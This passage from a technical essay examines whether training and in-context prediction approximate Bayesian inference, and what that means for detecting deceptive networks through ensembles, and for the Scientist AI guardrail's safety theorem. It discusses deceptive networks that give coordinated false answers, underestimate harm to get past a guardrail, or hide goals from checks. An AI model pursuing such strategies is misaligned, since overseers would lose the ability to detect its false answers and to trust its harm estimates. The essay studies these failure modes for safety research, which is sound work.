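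Disagreement was higher, in some cases several times as high, on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern within ordinary language. Separate runs agreed more on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. Larger models diverged for a period and then grew more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Safety training doesn't remove such differences. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that small models from separate pretraining runs of one recipe varied in which prompts they refused, with a correlation of 0.811 between runs, against 0.984 within one run.

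These results weaken Hubinger's objection for ordinary errors, because separate runs do differ, and they differ more on unfamiliar text, where a warning is most useful. They provide much less evidence about deception. Gaps in knowledge can lead two networks to different wrong guesses, but two deceptive networks might choose the same false answer because it serves the same purpose, and disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share.

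### Cheaper ways to approximate an average

Full training runs are expensive, so developers might train one network most of the way and then branch. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by continuing from the same partly trained model with the remaining data in different orders. The share of the disagreement lost was approximately

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

By this formula, sharing half of the run removes 63% of the disagreement that independent runs would have, and sharing 90% removes 82%. Pairs of low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a fixed network) trained separately on a late checkpoint disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as full branches from that checkpoint. Rewarding disagreement directly made the members differ more, but mostly by making each of them worse, so the pooled prediction improved little.

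If a network becomes deceptive before the branching point, every branch starts from a deceptive network. Kosoy's suggestion of adding noise has the same problem, unless the noise is strong enough to move the weights far from where they started.

More careful sampling methods start from trained networks and use noisy gradient steps to explore the posterior around them. In *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that this is now practical for mid-sized networks, because the sampling takes about as long as the original training. Their largest example fine-tunes a version of Llama 3 by sampling 218 million of its eight billion weights. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the sampled model gave the unfamiliar one the higher uncertainty score 95% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary SGD. Its loss on English text was slightly higher than with SGD,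 at 4.40 against 4.20.

This improves recognition of unfamiliar inputs, but the other 97% of the weights stayed fixed. If they contain the deceptive behaviour, every sampled network starts with it. Sommer and Rügamer also acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that such a sampler has reached a large network's posterior in a realistic amount of time.

They add that a deep ensemble validly approximates the posterior only in special cases. If the training sense were exactly true, that would be one such case, because each run would produce a sample from the posterior. In general, an ensemble gives equal weight to each network that SGD finds, whatever its posterior probability.

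A Gaussian process avoids repeated training and measures the disagreement about each new input. But the standard formulas use a table with an entry for every pair of training examples, which would be 10²⁴ entries for a trillion examples.

Kosoy also suggested testing each prediction by training a second network to give the opposite answer, then comparing how long the two networks took to train or how large their weights were. If the second network took only slightly longer to train or had only slightly larger weights, the system would treat the prediction as uncertain. This method deliberately trains a network that disagrees, rather than relying on a random start to produce one. However, it requires extra training for every prediction. A large network can also often memorise a single exception with little extra training or little increase in its weights, so the test might treat almost every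 prediction as uncertain.

### What averaging costs

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation per token as a single network, though it can run in the same time on five times the hardware. Sampling can take far more computation. Sommer and Rügamer compared recent Bayesian networks and found that inference could take up to 1,000 times as long as for an ordinary network, even with the work spread over ten processors. They think an organisation able to train a model on the scale of GPT-5 could store several copies of it, but they say the benefits of averaging over networks for open-ended text are still unclear.

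Developers will compare these costs with the cost of training a larger network. Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested had a higher loss than a single model with the same total number of weights, trained on the same data. The gap generally narrowed with size, and some ensembles had a lower loss on specialised text. If the fitted trends continue, ensembles will eventually have a lower loss on ordinary text too, because disagreement between their members falls more slowly than the gain from making a network larger. The researchers note that ensembles have already beaten larger models when developers reused their data extensively.

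*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers trained to make Bayesian predictions from tables of data in their context. An ensemble of these networks averages in both senses, over tasks within each network and over the networks themselves. Ensembles beat their average member at every size, and with 1,000 rows of data, an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next size up. Averaging improved the log score by 1.7–3.1% for amounts of data within the pretraining range and by 1.8–2.7% for amounts beyond it, so by this measure it helped no more beyond that range than within it.

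*Distillation* reduces the computation needed for inference by training a single "student" network on text generated by the ensemble. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this with ensembles of 300-million-weight models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Students trained on text from the individual members did better than those trained on text from the members' average.

Distilling the ensemble into a single network would remove the extra computation, but also most of the protection. The student is again one network with fixed weights, and its users can no longer see whether the ensemble's members disagreed. Kim and colleagues generated the teaching text without prompts. Such text might never include a rare situation in which only some members give false answers, and the student's behaviour in that situation would then depend on its own prior.

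### Training that continues during use

Shah, summarizing the imitation paper, writes that one solution for networks that behave well in training and fail afterwards is "to never stop training". Continual training would let a network learn from true outcomes during use, which a network with fixed weights never does, but it would not produce an average over networks.

If training yields a single network, SGD has to turn a deceptive network into an honest one, rather than shift weight to an honest one already present in a mixture. Suppose the network gives false answers about a thousand unrelated topics. Training on the true answer to one question might correct the underlying tendency, but it might also teach the network only a single exception. If each correction teaches only one exception, the network could give a thousand false answers before training removed them all. Mixture dominance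 doesn't limit this number, because there is no honest network whose prior weight could be used in the formula.

Another problem is that continual training corrects a false answer only after someone has received it and discovered the truth. Cohen described the imitator, along with Kosoy's related work, as a way to monitor uncertainty and avoid mistakes instead of correcting them later. That requires comparing at least two hypotheses, and retraining a single network can't replace that comparison.

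An arrangement that takes less compute would keep several trained networks fixed and update only each network's weight in their average. If K networks start with equal weights, mixture dominance guarantees that the average's total loss is at most the best member's plus ln K, which is 1.6 nats for five networks. This bound applies to a real ensemble if one member is honest and the system keeps learning true outcomes. But it limits only the total loss over the whole period of use, so a deceptive member that predicts ordinary text slightly better than the honest one can still gain weight and then distort the average for a long time. Developers could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for each member, or by having the system ask for help whenever members disagree strongly, but neither measure works if every member is deceptive.

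### Measuring agreement on false answers

The dispute over ensembles depends on how often a training recipe produces a deceptive network and how often deceptive networks from separate runs give the same false answers. Suppose that, across many similar recipes, a fifth of the trained networks answer some question falsely. If runs are independent, two networks from the same recipe will both be wrong about 4% of the time. If the outcome depends only on the recipe, both will be wrong 20% of the time. Tests on ordinary text can't distinguish these cases, because deceptive and honest networks give the same answers there.

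Researchers could create suitable conditions by training a few hundred small networks, each from different starting weights, on questions where the true answer is always the one a grader would approve. They would then ask questions where truth and approval differ. A network that has learned to give the approved answer isn't necessarily planning anything, but it fits the training data as well as an honest one and predictably gives false answers to these new questions. Repeating the experiment with larger networks and different training recipes would show whether the networks' false answers become more correlated as size increases, as Hubinger expects, and whether mixing recipes reduces the correlation.

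The experiment would also provide evidence on whether SGD resembles a MAP search. If every run of a recipe learns the same rule, either training behaves like a MAP search or the posterior is so concentrated that the difference doesn't matter. Extra runs would then use more compute without adding protection, and developers would have to change the data or the prior instead. If honest and approval-seeking networks both appear regularly, even a small ensemble would often contain both kinds, and the system could ask for guidance when they disagree.

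## Why evidence for one sense does not establish the other

One test of the training sense is to train a network many times and count how often each function results. Most experiments with transformers test the in-context sense instead, by examining the predictions of a network whose weights are fixed. Either claim can be true when the other is false, as two examples with coin flips show.

### Exact inference without random training

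Suppose a network has one adjustable number, a, and gives heads a probability of

(heads + a)/(flips + 2a)

If a is 1, this is Laplace's formula, the exact posterior predictive for coins whose biases are drawn from a uniform prior. The training set contains 1,800 sequences of two flips, each from a new coin. The two flips match in exactly 1,200 of them, the expected number for such coins. The optimiser always starts at a = 5, uses the whole training set at every step, and moves downhill in small steps with no noise.

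The network initially assigns a probability of 6/11, or about 0.55, to the second flip matching the first. The loss is lowest when this probability is 2/3, which happens only at a = 1. Training therefore lowers a to 1, and the trained network gives the exact Bayesian answer for any number of heads and tails. For example, after ten heads in a row, it assigns a probability of 11/12 to another head.

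The training sense is false for this procedure, because every training run ends at a = 1. Under a flat prior over a, about a third of the posterior probability lies below 0.9 or above 1.1, so about a third of runs would end there if the training sense were true.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains why training without noise can give a different result from Bayesian sampling with the noise lowered to zero. If a noisy sampler first reaches its long-run distribution and the noise then falls towards zero, the weights end up where the loss is lowest. If there is no noise from the beginning, the weights can stay in a shallow valley near the starting point. The coin network has only one valley, so both methods lead to a = 1. But that is only the most probable value (the MAP choice), and the ordinary posterior is spread around it.

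Real training runs start from random weights, which restores some of the spread in the functions they find. Mingard and colleagues compared their digit classifiers with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to very wide networks trained in infinitely small steps. The kernel's average error was 1.69%, close to that of both SGD and the Bayesian samples. But the functions it found accounted for only 77.5% of the Bayesian samples and 65.8% of the SGD runs. So training procedures with similar accuracy can return particular functions at quite different frequencies.

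### Exact posterior sampling without in-context inference

Now suppose that every network in the class ignores its context and always gives heads the same probability, q. The training set has 1,000 sequences of ten flips, and half of the 10,000 flips are heads. Each sequence comes from a new coin whose bias is drawn from a uniform prior. With a uniform prior over q, the posterior is centred on 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.005. Training draws q from exactly this posterior, so the resulting network is Bayesian in the training sense.

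The exact in-context probability that the next flip is heads is 11/12 after ten heads in the prompt and 1/12 after ten tails, but the trained network gives about 0.5 in both cases. More training data would only bring its output closer to 0.5.

Averaging over all the networks would hardly help. If a Bayesian average over every value of q also updated on the ten heads, its predicted probability of heads on the next flip would be 5,011/10,012, or 0.5005. Under every hypothesis in the average, the training flips and the prompt come from one coin, so ten more flips barely matter after 10,000. The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a class of hypotheses that leaves out the real structure of the data.

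### Which sense each experiment tests

An experiment can change the training conditions and still test only the in-context sense. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) varied the number and length of pretraining prompts, then measured how far a transformer's predictions were from the exact Bayesian ones. It did not measure how often training produces each network.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports a more demanding comparison, using problems on which even the exact Bayesian estimator makes sizeable errors. The transformer's results were still very close to the estimator's. This is good evidence for the in-context sense, because another accurate method would probably make different errors, but it is not evidence about what other training runs would produce.

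| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Sense it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aswadi and colleagues | Prompts and number of training tasks | Which tasks the network's continuations imply | In-context | How often training returns such a network |
| Feder and Urbanke | Source of the text, with fixed weights | Loss compared with exact Bayesian prediction | In-context | Which other networks fit the training data |
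| Falck and colleagues | Type of data in the prompt | Whether a model's own continuations shift its predictions | In-context | How training selected the model |
| Mingard and colleagues | Random start, optimiser and architecture | How often training returns each function | Training | In-context inference, since the classifiers had no prompts |
| Peleg and Hein | Starting scale, width and depth | Accuracy of SGD compared with random search | Training | In-context inference |
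| Wurgaft and colleagues | Number of tasks, length of training and width | Fit to a weighted average of two strategies | In-context, with a Bayesian model of how it changes during training | How often repeated runs return the same function |

Wurgaft and colleagues come closest to covering both senses, but each of their fits used 11 training runs that differed in the number of tasks. They also found that gradually lowering the step size brought the networks closer to the predicted path from generalising to memorising. The posterior in their formula doesn't depend on the step size, so how well the formula fits depends partly on how the researchers ran the optimiser.

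### Why low loss favours networks that use their context

The class of constant networks is artificial, because none of its members can use the context. Suppose we add one network that uses Laplace's formula. On ten flips of a coin with a random bias, its expected log loss is 5.85, compared with 6.93 for a network that always predicts 0.5. Over 1,000 sequences, the expected difference is about 1,077, which makes the training data about 10⁴⁶⁸ times as likely under Laplace's formula. Even if this network had a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would still have almost all of the posterior.

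A posterior sampler would therefore return the network that counts heads and tails, but so would any optimiser that finds the lowest loss. In such a case, in-context inference is weak evidence that training samples from a posterior, because a training process with no randomness would produce it too.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of this argument in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*. They use *prequential coding*, a way of compressing data in which a learner predicts each item from the items before it. The length of the code is the learner's cumulative log loss, so better predictions give a shorter code. A learner can keep this loss low only if it generalises from few examples, which usually means finding a simple rule. Training on next-token prediction therefore rewards networks that find simple rules in their context.

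In one study, networks trained to predict the next example generalised better than networks trained only to predict examples already in their context. The researchers also found that current methods can underfit and fail on new kinds of task.

To carry the bound on deceptive hypotheses over to a trained network, we'd need much more than a low average loss. Let M be a mixture in which the true source has prior weight w, and let N be the network. Suppose that for every sequence x that could occur in use,

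N(x) ≥ c × M(x)

where c is some positive constant. Mixture dominance then limits the network's excess loss to

ln(1/w) + ln(1/c)

With w = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the limit is 5.3. A low training loss can't establish this condition, because the condition must hold even on sequences that training never covered. No positive c works for the network that reverses its predictions after the letter Z, because the probability it gives to the actual flips after a Z keeps shrinking relative to the probability it is compared with.

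The limit also depends on w, which nobody knows for an ordinary language model. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes being unable to know or control the latent variable as a major obstacle to making in-context learning more Bayesian. The paper proposes training a transformer to infer its prior from several related datasets placed in the context before the task. Designers could then influence the prior by choosing the datasets, but they would still need evidence that the network uses those datasets correctly in unfamiliar situations.

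### Where a preference for simple hypotheses comes from

A simplicity bias could also connect the two senses, because training that favours simple networks might produce networks that favour simple explanations of their context. But Bayesian inference can produce this preference independently of the training process.

Suppose half of all coins are fair and the other half have biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Someone flips one coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. The coin is about eight times as likely to have come from the fair group as from the other, even though the other group includes biases at or near 0.5. That group spreads its probability over many biases, most of which fit the result badly. Statisticians call this effect the *Bayesian Occam's razor*. With 60 heads the two groups are about equally likely, and with 70 the group with random biases is over 400 times as likely.

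Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers apply Occam's razor by training them on an equal mixture of two kinds of Markov chain. The next symbol depends only on the previous symbol in an order-1 chain, and on the previous three in an order-3 chain. Every order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, so order-3 chains can explain anything that order-1 chains can. For long sequences, the trade-off between fit and complexity has the same form as the free-energy formula in singular learning theory, with a penalty of (k/2) × log T, where k is the number of probabilities that the data have to determine and T is the length of the sequence. With three symbols, k is 6 for order 1 and 54 for order 3, so if both kinds of chain fit equally well, the order-1 chain is more probable.

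The transformers behaved as this trade-off predicts. Given a new order-1 sequence, they based their predictions on what had followed the latest symbol earlier in the sequence, while for an order-3 sequence they used the last three symbols. The same preference appeared in linear regression, where half of the training tasks used only half of the input features. When the examples in a prompt fitted both kinds of task perfectly, the network's predictions were closer to the simpler solution.

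To find out where the preference for simple hypotheses came from, they trained other transformers only on the more complex tasks, and the preference disappeared. Networks trained only on order-3 chains no longer switched to the order-1 rule when they read order-1 sequences, and the regression networks used every feature even when half were irrelevant. In these experiments, the preference came from having simple tasks in the training data, and training a transformer by gradient descent was not enough to produce it on its own.

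The training process still had some influence. As Deora and colleagues raised the share of order-1 sequences, the order-3 rule became harder for the networks to learn, though larger batches partly offset this. The smallest network learned only the order-1 rule. With long prompts, an ideal Bayesian would recognise order-3 sequences at any of these mixtures, and batch size would make no difference. Training and capacity therefore help determine which hypotheses a network can use in context, even if it learns from the data to prefer the simpler ones.

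The researchers also gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, examples consistent with two rules. The simple rule copied the first of several binary digits, and the complex one took the majority of three others. On a new example where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple one. When only the complex rule fitted the examples, its answers matched that rule more often. These results show a similar preference in a model trained on ordinary text, but they can't establish its cause, because nobody can retrain GPT-4 without simple tasks. The researchers leave open how gradient descent leads to this kind of selection.

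Wurgaft and colleagues give training a larger role by including its simplicity bias in their model. They assume this bias rather than derive it, but they report that their formula does not fit the networks' behaviour without it. If they are right, training affects the prior a network uses in context.

To support the bound, this connection would have to guarantee that the honest source has substantial prior weight. Simplicity alone can't guarantee that, because the prior also depends on how common each source is.

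Researchers could measure the weight that a small network gives each persona. Aswadi and colleagues suggest training a transformer on a mixture of personas and using their method to track the posterior over personas before, during and after exposure to examples of bad behaviour. If the experiment works, it would measure how much weight a harmful persona has at each stage, but not how often training produces a network that behaves badly for other reasons.

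### From small weights to short programs

Another possible link concerns *weight decay*, a common technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that, for one kind of network, small weights correspond to short programs. The result covers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed number of digits. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest total size of the weights that compute it is proportional to about

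K / log₂ K

for large K. For a program of a million bits, that is roughly 50,000 times the contribution of the smallest non-zero weight.

Musat's analysis implies that the best possible network under weight decay compresses the training data about as well as the MAP hypothesis under a prior that favours short programs, if developers set the decay strength correctly. This connects an ordinary training objective to a Bayesian prior, but it concerns only the single best network, and Musat does not analyse whether training finds it.

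The comparison is also too coarse to rule out deception. Under the theorem, the ratio of the two total code lengths approaches one as tasks become more complex. If the best total is a billion bits, a network could be a million bits worse and still be within 0.1% of it. Changing an honest network into a deceptive one might take only a few dozen bits. Weight decay would exclude the deceptive version only if the honest network were simpler and training missed the optimum by less than the small difference between the two.

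Musat also looked for a connection between whole priors, which the training sense would need. The theorem shows that, for very large networks of this kind with independently drawn random weights, either the chance of drawing a network with small weights approaches zero or almost no network drawn ever produces output. Neither case establishes this connection. Some priors in the first case might still correspond to sensible priors over programs, but nobody has shown that they do.

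### Inferring one sense from the other

Showing that a network's outputs match a Bayesian average does not show that training selected against deceptive networks. If deceptive networks pass every test of in-context inference, as honest ones do, a pass leaves the probability of deception unchanged. Even if a deceptive network had a 10% chance of failing, a pass would lower a 20% probability of deception only to 18.4%.

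Conversely, training that favours honest networks does not ensure that the trained network will give little weight to deceptive sources in its context. Suppose training samples exactly from the posterior, and every network with noticeable posterior probability predicts text accurately and has no aims of its own. If 30% of the training documents come from authors who start out truthful and later lie, each of these networks will give such authors a weight of about 0.3 at the start of a new document. Training more networks and averaging their predictions would not change that weight. To lower it, developers would have to change the training text or supply evidence in the prompt that the author is honest.

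## The Scientist AI predictor, a safety argument that uses both senses

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it without having goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as pursuing intelligence while limiting the system's goal-directedness and its means of acting on the world.

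*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into two arguments. The accuracy argument is that a single network's answers can approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is close to the in-context sense. The safety argument is that training will rarely produce a dangerous network. Like the training sense, it concerns which networks training selects.

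### Claims, facts and withheld answers

The core of the design is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability that y is true. Its target is the posterior P(y | x, D), where D is the training data.

An ordinary language model learns what people write, which may be false. The Scientist AI would train on much the same text, but with labels. Most sentences would become *communication acts*, which record who claimed what, and when. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as facts.

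The predictor then has to explain why people made their claims. Suppose the data record a flat-earth society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The members may have made the claim because it is true, or because they share a false belief. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes explanations like these, and the predictor gives each a probability. One explanation is always that the claim is true, so the predictor gets practice at judging facts even on topics where the data contain only claims. Users can then ask whether something is true rather than what a person would say about it.

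Before releasing an answer, ordinary program code uses the same predictor to estimate how the release would affect the chance of a harmful event H, which the designers describe in words. This check is the *guardrail*. It withholds the answer if

log odds of H after release − log odds of H after withholding ≥ α

Suppose the predictor gives H a probability of 0.002 if the answer is released and 0.001 otherwise. Release raises the log odds by 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold α of 0.5 blocks the answer. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates, it fails if the predictor underestimates harm in the relevant cases.

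### One network that approximates a posterior

If the accuracy argument is right, the network answers as if it were averaging over causal models of the world:

network's answer ≈ Σ P(model | x, D) × P(y | model, x)

Like the in-context sense, this describes the outputs of one network with fixed weights. But the designers choose the prior, perhaps favouring causal models with short descriptions, and both the training data and the context count as evidence.

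Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the network's answers equal the posterior and positive otherwise. In their 2025 proposal, they argued that a system with a single optimum like this becomes safer with more computing power, because training gets closer to the optimum. The 2026 paper sets out what the objective and the labelling must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for the labelling.

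It also assumes that, as training continues, the network's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions that come up in use. Given this assumption, a two-line proof shows that overconfident answers become rare. For example, the network will seldom give more than 0.95 to a statement whose posterior probability is below 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that the result allows any error on a sufficiently rare question. A network that reverses its coin predictions after the letter Z would satisfy the result if Z almost never came up.

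Another risk is that the statements change their meaning inside the network. Bengio (2025) named this risk in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* when an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a network to report what it internally treats as true.) Bengio had arguments that the meanings wouldn't change but couldn't rule it out, and suggested testing for it.

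### The chance of a dangerous predictor

No real network reaches a loss of exactly zero, so the safety argument is about the imperfect predictors that training might return. A predictor Q is *dangerous* if

log odds of H with Q in use − log odds of H if the system never answers > A

where A is a limit that the designers choose, and the guardrail is in place. Both probabilities come from the ideal posterior, not from Q. Suppose the posterior puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million if the system never answers and at one in 10,000 with Q in use. The log odds rise by 4.6, so Q is dangerous if A is 1.

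The researchers then sort predictors into *loss bands*. Each band contains all the predictors whose training loss lies within a narrow interval, such as 0.50 to 0.51. Two numbers describe how common dangerous predictors are:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

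Let ν_t be the probability distribution over predictors after t training steps. The main theorem, numbered 5.26, states that

ν_t(dangerous predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof averages over the bands. Suppose there are three bands, in which 1, 4 and 2 random networks in a million are dangerous, and training multiplies these shares by at most 10. The probability that the trained network is dangerous is then at most 40 in a million, whichever band it ends up in.

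Within a low-loss band, the share of dangerous networks before training is the share that guess and check would find among networks that predict as well as the trained one. If a posterior weights each network only by its initial frequency and its loss, dangerous networks make up the same share of the posterior within that band. C_bad therefore measures how far training departs from the training sense toward dangerous networks. If training sampled exactly from such a posterior, C_bad would be about 1.

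Under mixture dominance, an honest hypothesis can come to outweigh deceptive ones that start with most of the weight, as long as the system averages over hypotheses and keeps updating. Theorem 5.26 instead applies to a single network with fixed weights, but it is useful only if dangerous networks are rare. If the product C_bad × R_shell is one in 1,000, up to one training run in 1,000 may return a dangerous network, and the theorem does not limit the harm that network can do.

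The proof requires only that C_bad be finite, so even a value of a billion would satisfy it. The safety argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking the product is small.

### Training that ignores consequences

To keep C_bad small, Bengio and colleagues require training to be *consequence-invariant*. Training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what would happen after people used its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning from effects in the world, and choosing between saved versions of a network by their errors in use. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers.

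The formal version of this condition uses a symmetry. Take any relabelling of future outcomes, σ, that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will flip next year. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike:

ν(σQ_t | σQ_(t−1)) = ν(Q_t | Q_(t−1))

An objective that favoured predictors for making heads more likely would break this rule, because the relabelling would reverse its preference.

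In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-fulfilling. Swapping up and down is a valid relabelling. A predictor with this symmetry that pushes the number up from 3 must push it down from −3, so it can't steer towards 5 from every position. It can still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

But the requirement applies to training, and a trained network can break the symmetry through its own errors. If the starting distribution is also symmetric, a network that steers towards 5 is as likely as one that steers towards −5, but neither has to be unlikely. Harms such as escaping human oversight have no obvious harmless counterpart of equal prior probability. The symmetry therefore rules out a direct push towards a chosen outcome, but the safety argument still depends on dangerous networks being rare.

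### A compact goal behind many errors

The researchers expect dangerous networks to be rare because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user. If a random network in the band made each of these 10,000 errors independently with probability 1/100, the share of dangerous networks would be 10^(−20,000). This calculation is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Bengio made a similar calculation for the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of 10^(−200).

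A program that plays well enough to win one game needn't be any longer to win a thousand, although the same arithmetic would put the chance of winning 1,000 games at 10^(−200,000). Likewise, a network with the rule "underestimate harm whenever that helps to bring about H" doesn't need each error to arise by a separate coincidence. If the rule takes 1,000 extra bits to specify, and each bit halves its share of weight space, the share is about 10^(−301). A network that predicts scheming people well may already contain most of what the rule needs. If the rule needs only 30 more bits, the share is about one in a billion.

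In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could do only by extraordinary luck. Typical random networks are harmless because they can't do anything useful. But R_shell also covers the extremely rare random networks that predict as well as a trained one, and those would be highly capable.

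Appendix B of the 2026 paper gives a geometric version of the rarity argument. In its simplest case, a predictor's errors are a random direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each possible question, and m of these dimensions matter for H. On average, a share m/d of the squared error falls in the harmful dimensions. The probability that this share reaches some higher value v is at most

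e^(−(d/2) × D)

where D is the KL divergence between a coin with bias v and one with bias m/d. With a million dimensions, 100 of them harmful, and v at 0.001, the probability is below 10^(−304). The general version limits the share of dangerous predictors in a band after training to

e^(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

Here dΨ is the rarity due to the geometry, N is the number of error patterns that could lead to H, K₀ corrects for an uneven starting distribution, and K is the effect of training. The researchers expect K and ln N to grow with m, which is far smaller than d.

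In a real network, the same weights help produce the answers to many questions, so its errors don't point in a random direction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity "can collapse" if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss that take up a large volume. A compact deceptive goal could produce such errors.

The paper's main reply is that any dangerous predictor must give false answers about harm, whatever the cause, and that the loss penalises those answers. The objective must give questions about harm a minimum total weight. Suppose these questions get 1% of the weight, spread evenly over ten billion questions, and a dangerous predictor needs to answer only 10,000 of them falsely, adding 10 nats to the loss on each. This adds 0.01 × 10^(−6) × 10 = 10^(−7) nats to the average loss. A network without these false answers but with a few more ordinary errors would have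 the same loss, so dangerous predictors could be in any loss band down to about that level.

The researchers also expect a hidden goal to show up in the Explainer's statements or to make the network's probabilities inconsistent, which would raise the loss. They accept that this check may miss beliefs that the network can't express in words.

### Whether gradient descent preserves the initial frequencies

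According to Bengio and colleagues, consequence-invariant training can favour dangerous networks only if danger happens to correlate with something that affects training, such as the size of the gradient or the curvature of the loss.

The digit experiment by Mingard and colleagues roughly indicates how much training can change frequencies. Functions outside the list shared by both methods were about 58 times as common in SGD runs as in Bayesian samples, and about 108 times as common with 20% random labels. Exact posterior sampling would give a ratio of about 1. A hundredfold increase would hardly matter if R_shell were one in a trillion, but the experiment couldn't measure the effect on functions that rare. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that the increase also depends on the scale of the starting weights.

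The researchers expect K to be roughly proportional to m, the number of coordinated errors. In the chatbot example, m could be 10,000, and training could then multiply the share of dangerous networks by something like e^(10,000). The geometric argument still holds with a factor this large because d is much larger than m. But if a compact rule sets the initial share at 10^(−301), the same factor makes the bound useless.

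*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that refuting one argument for why harmful goals would emerge is not strong evidence that they won't. Consequence-invariant training removes the direct reward for influencing the world. But it still rewards a network for modelling people who plan and deceive, because doing so improves its predictions, and nobody has shown how often that ability would come with a dangerous goal. The researchers suggest that adding noise to training might reduce any accidental concentration on dangerous networks, but they say this needs further study.

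### What the ideal posterior can miss

By definition, a predictor counts as dangerous only if the ideal posterior reflects the danger. Suppose the data can't distinguish an honest account of some technology from a deceptive hypothesis that wrongly implies it is safe, and the deceptive hypothesis has 99% of the posterior weight. The posterior may then put the risk far too low, but a predictor that matches it exactly still doesn't count as dangerous. It will repeat the mistake until someone retrains it on better data.

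Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior dominated by a malicious agent would predict that agent's harms, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This works for a hypothesis that describes a malicious agent truthfully, but not for one that makes false predictions about the harm itself. They rely on a neutral prior to protect against such false hypotheses, and expect it to give little weight to mechanisms that could sustain a harmful plan. They separately assume that a system guided by the ideal posterior would stay within the limit A.

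Accurate predictions can cause problems too. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives the example of self-fulfilling prophecies, which can arise even with the best possible predictor. If people vote for whichever candidate the system expects to win, a forecast of either result can come true. The Scientist AI design treats releasing a forecast as an action whose consequences must be predicted. If several forecasts would make themselves true, the surrounding code selects one using explicit rules that people can audit.

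*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier theorem by Bengio and collaborators about a guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory. That theorem requires realizability, and the post argues that checking this for an open-ended system amounts to solving the safety problem the theorem was meant to address. The inequality in theorem 5.26 doesn't require realizability because it measures danger by the posterior. But the wider framework still requires a correct causal model among the hypotheses, and without one the posterior may misjudge real harm.

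### What a working system would need

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee requires training a model from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing one. He expected early versions to fall short of some of the conditions but still be useful as guardrails. In the statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The 2026 paper proposes experiments but reports none.

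*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, doubts that a system can learn what causes what without acting. Bengio and colleagues allow separate code to gather information, however, and the training data can include records of other people's experiments. The critique also warns that an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent. The guardrail should withhold any plan it classifies as harmful. The theorem still doesn't cover agents built with the predictor, and their paper leaves both those agents and deliberate misuse for later work.

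To test R_shell and C_bad, the researchers suggest training many predictors from different random starts, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would show much less. Even 3,000 safe networks would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 1,000 trained networks in that group are dangerous. Researchers could also check whether gradients or curvature predict which networks in a group are dangerous. If so, training could favour those networks even without a signal about consequences.
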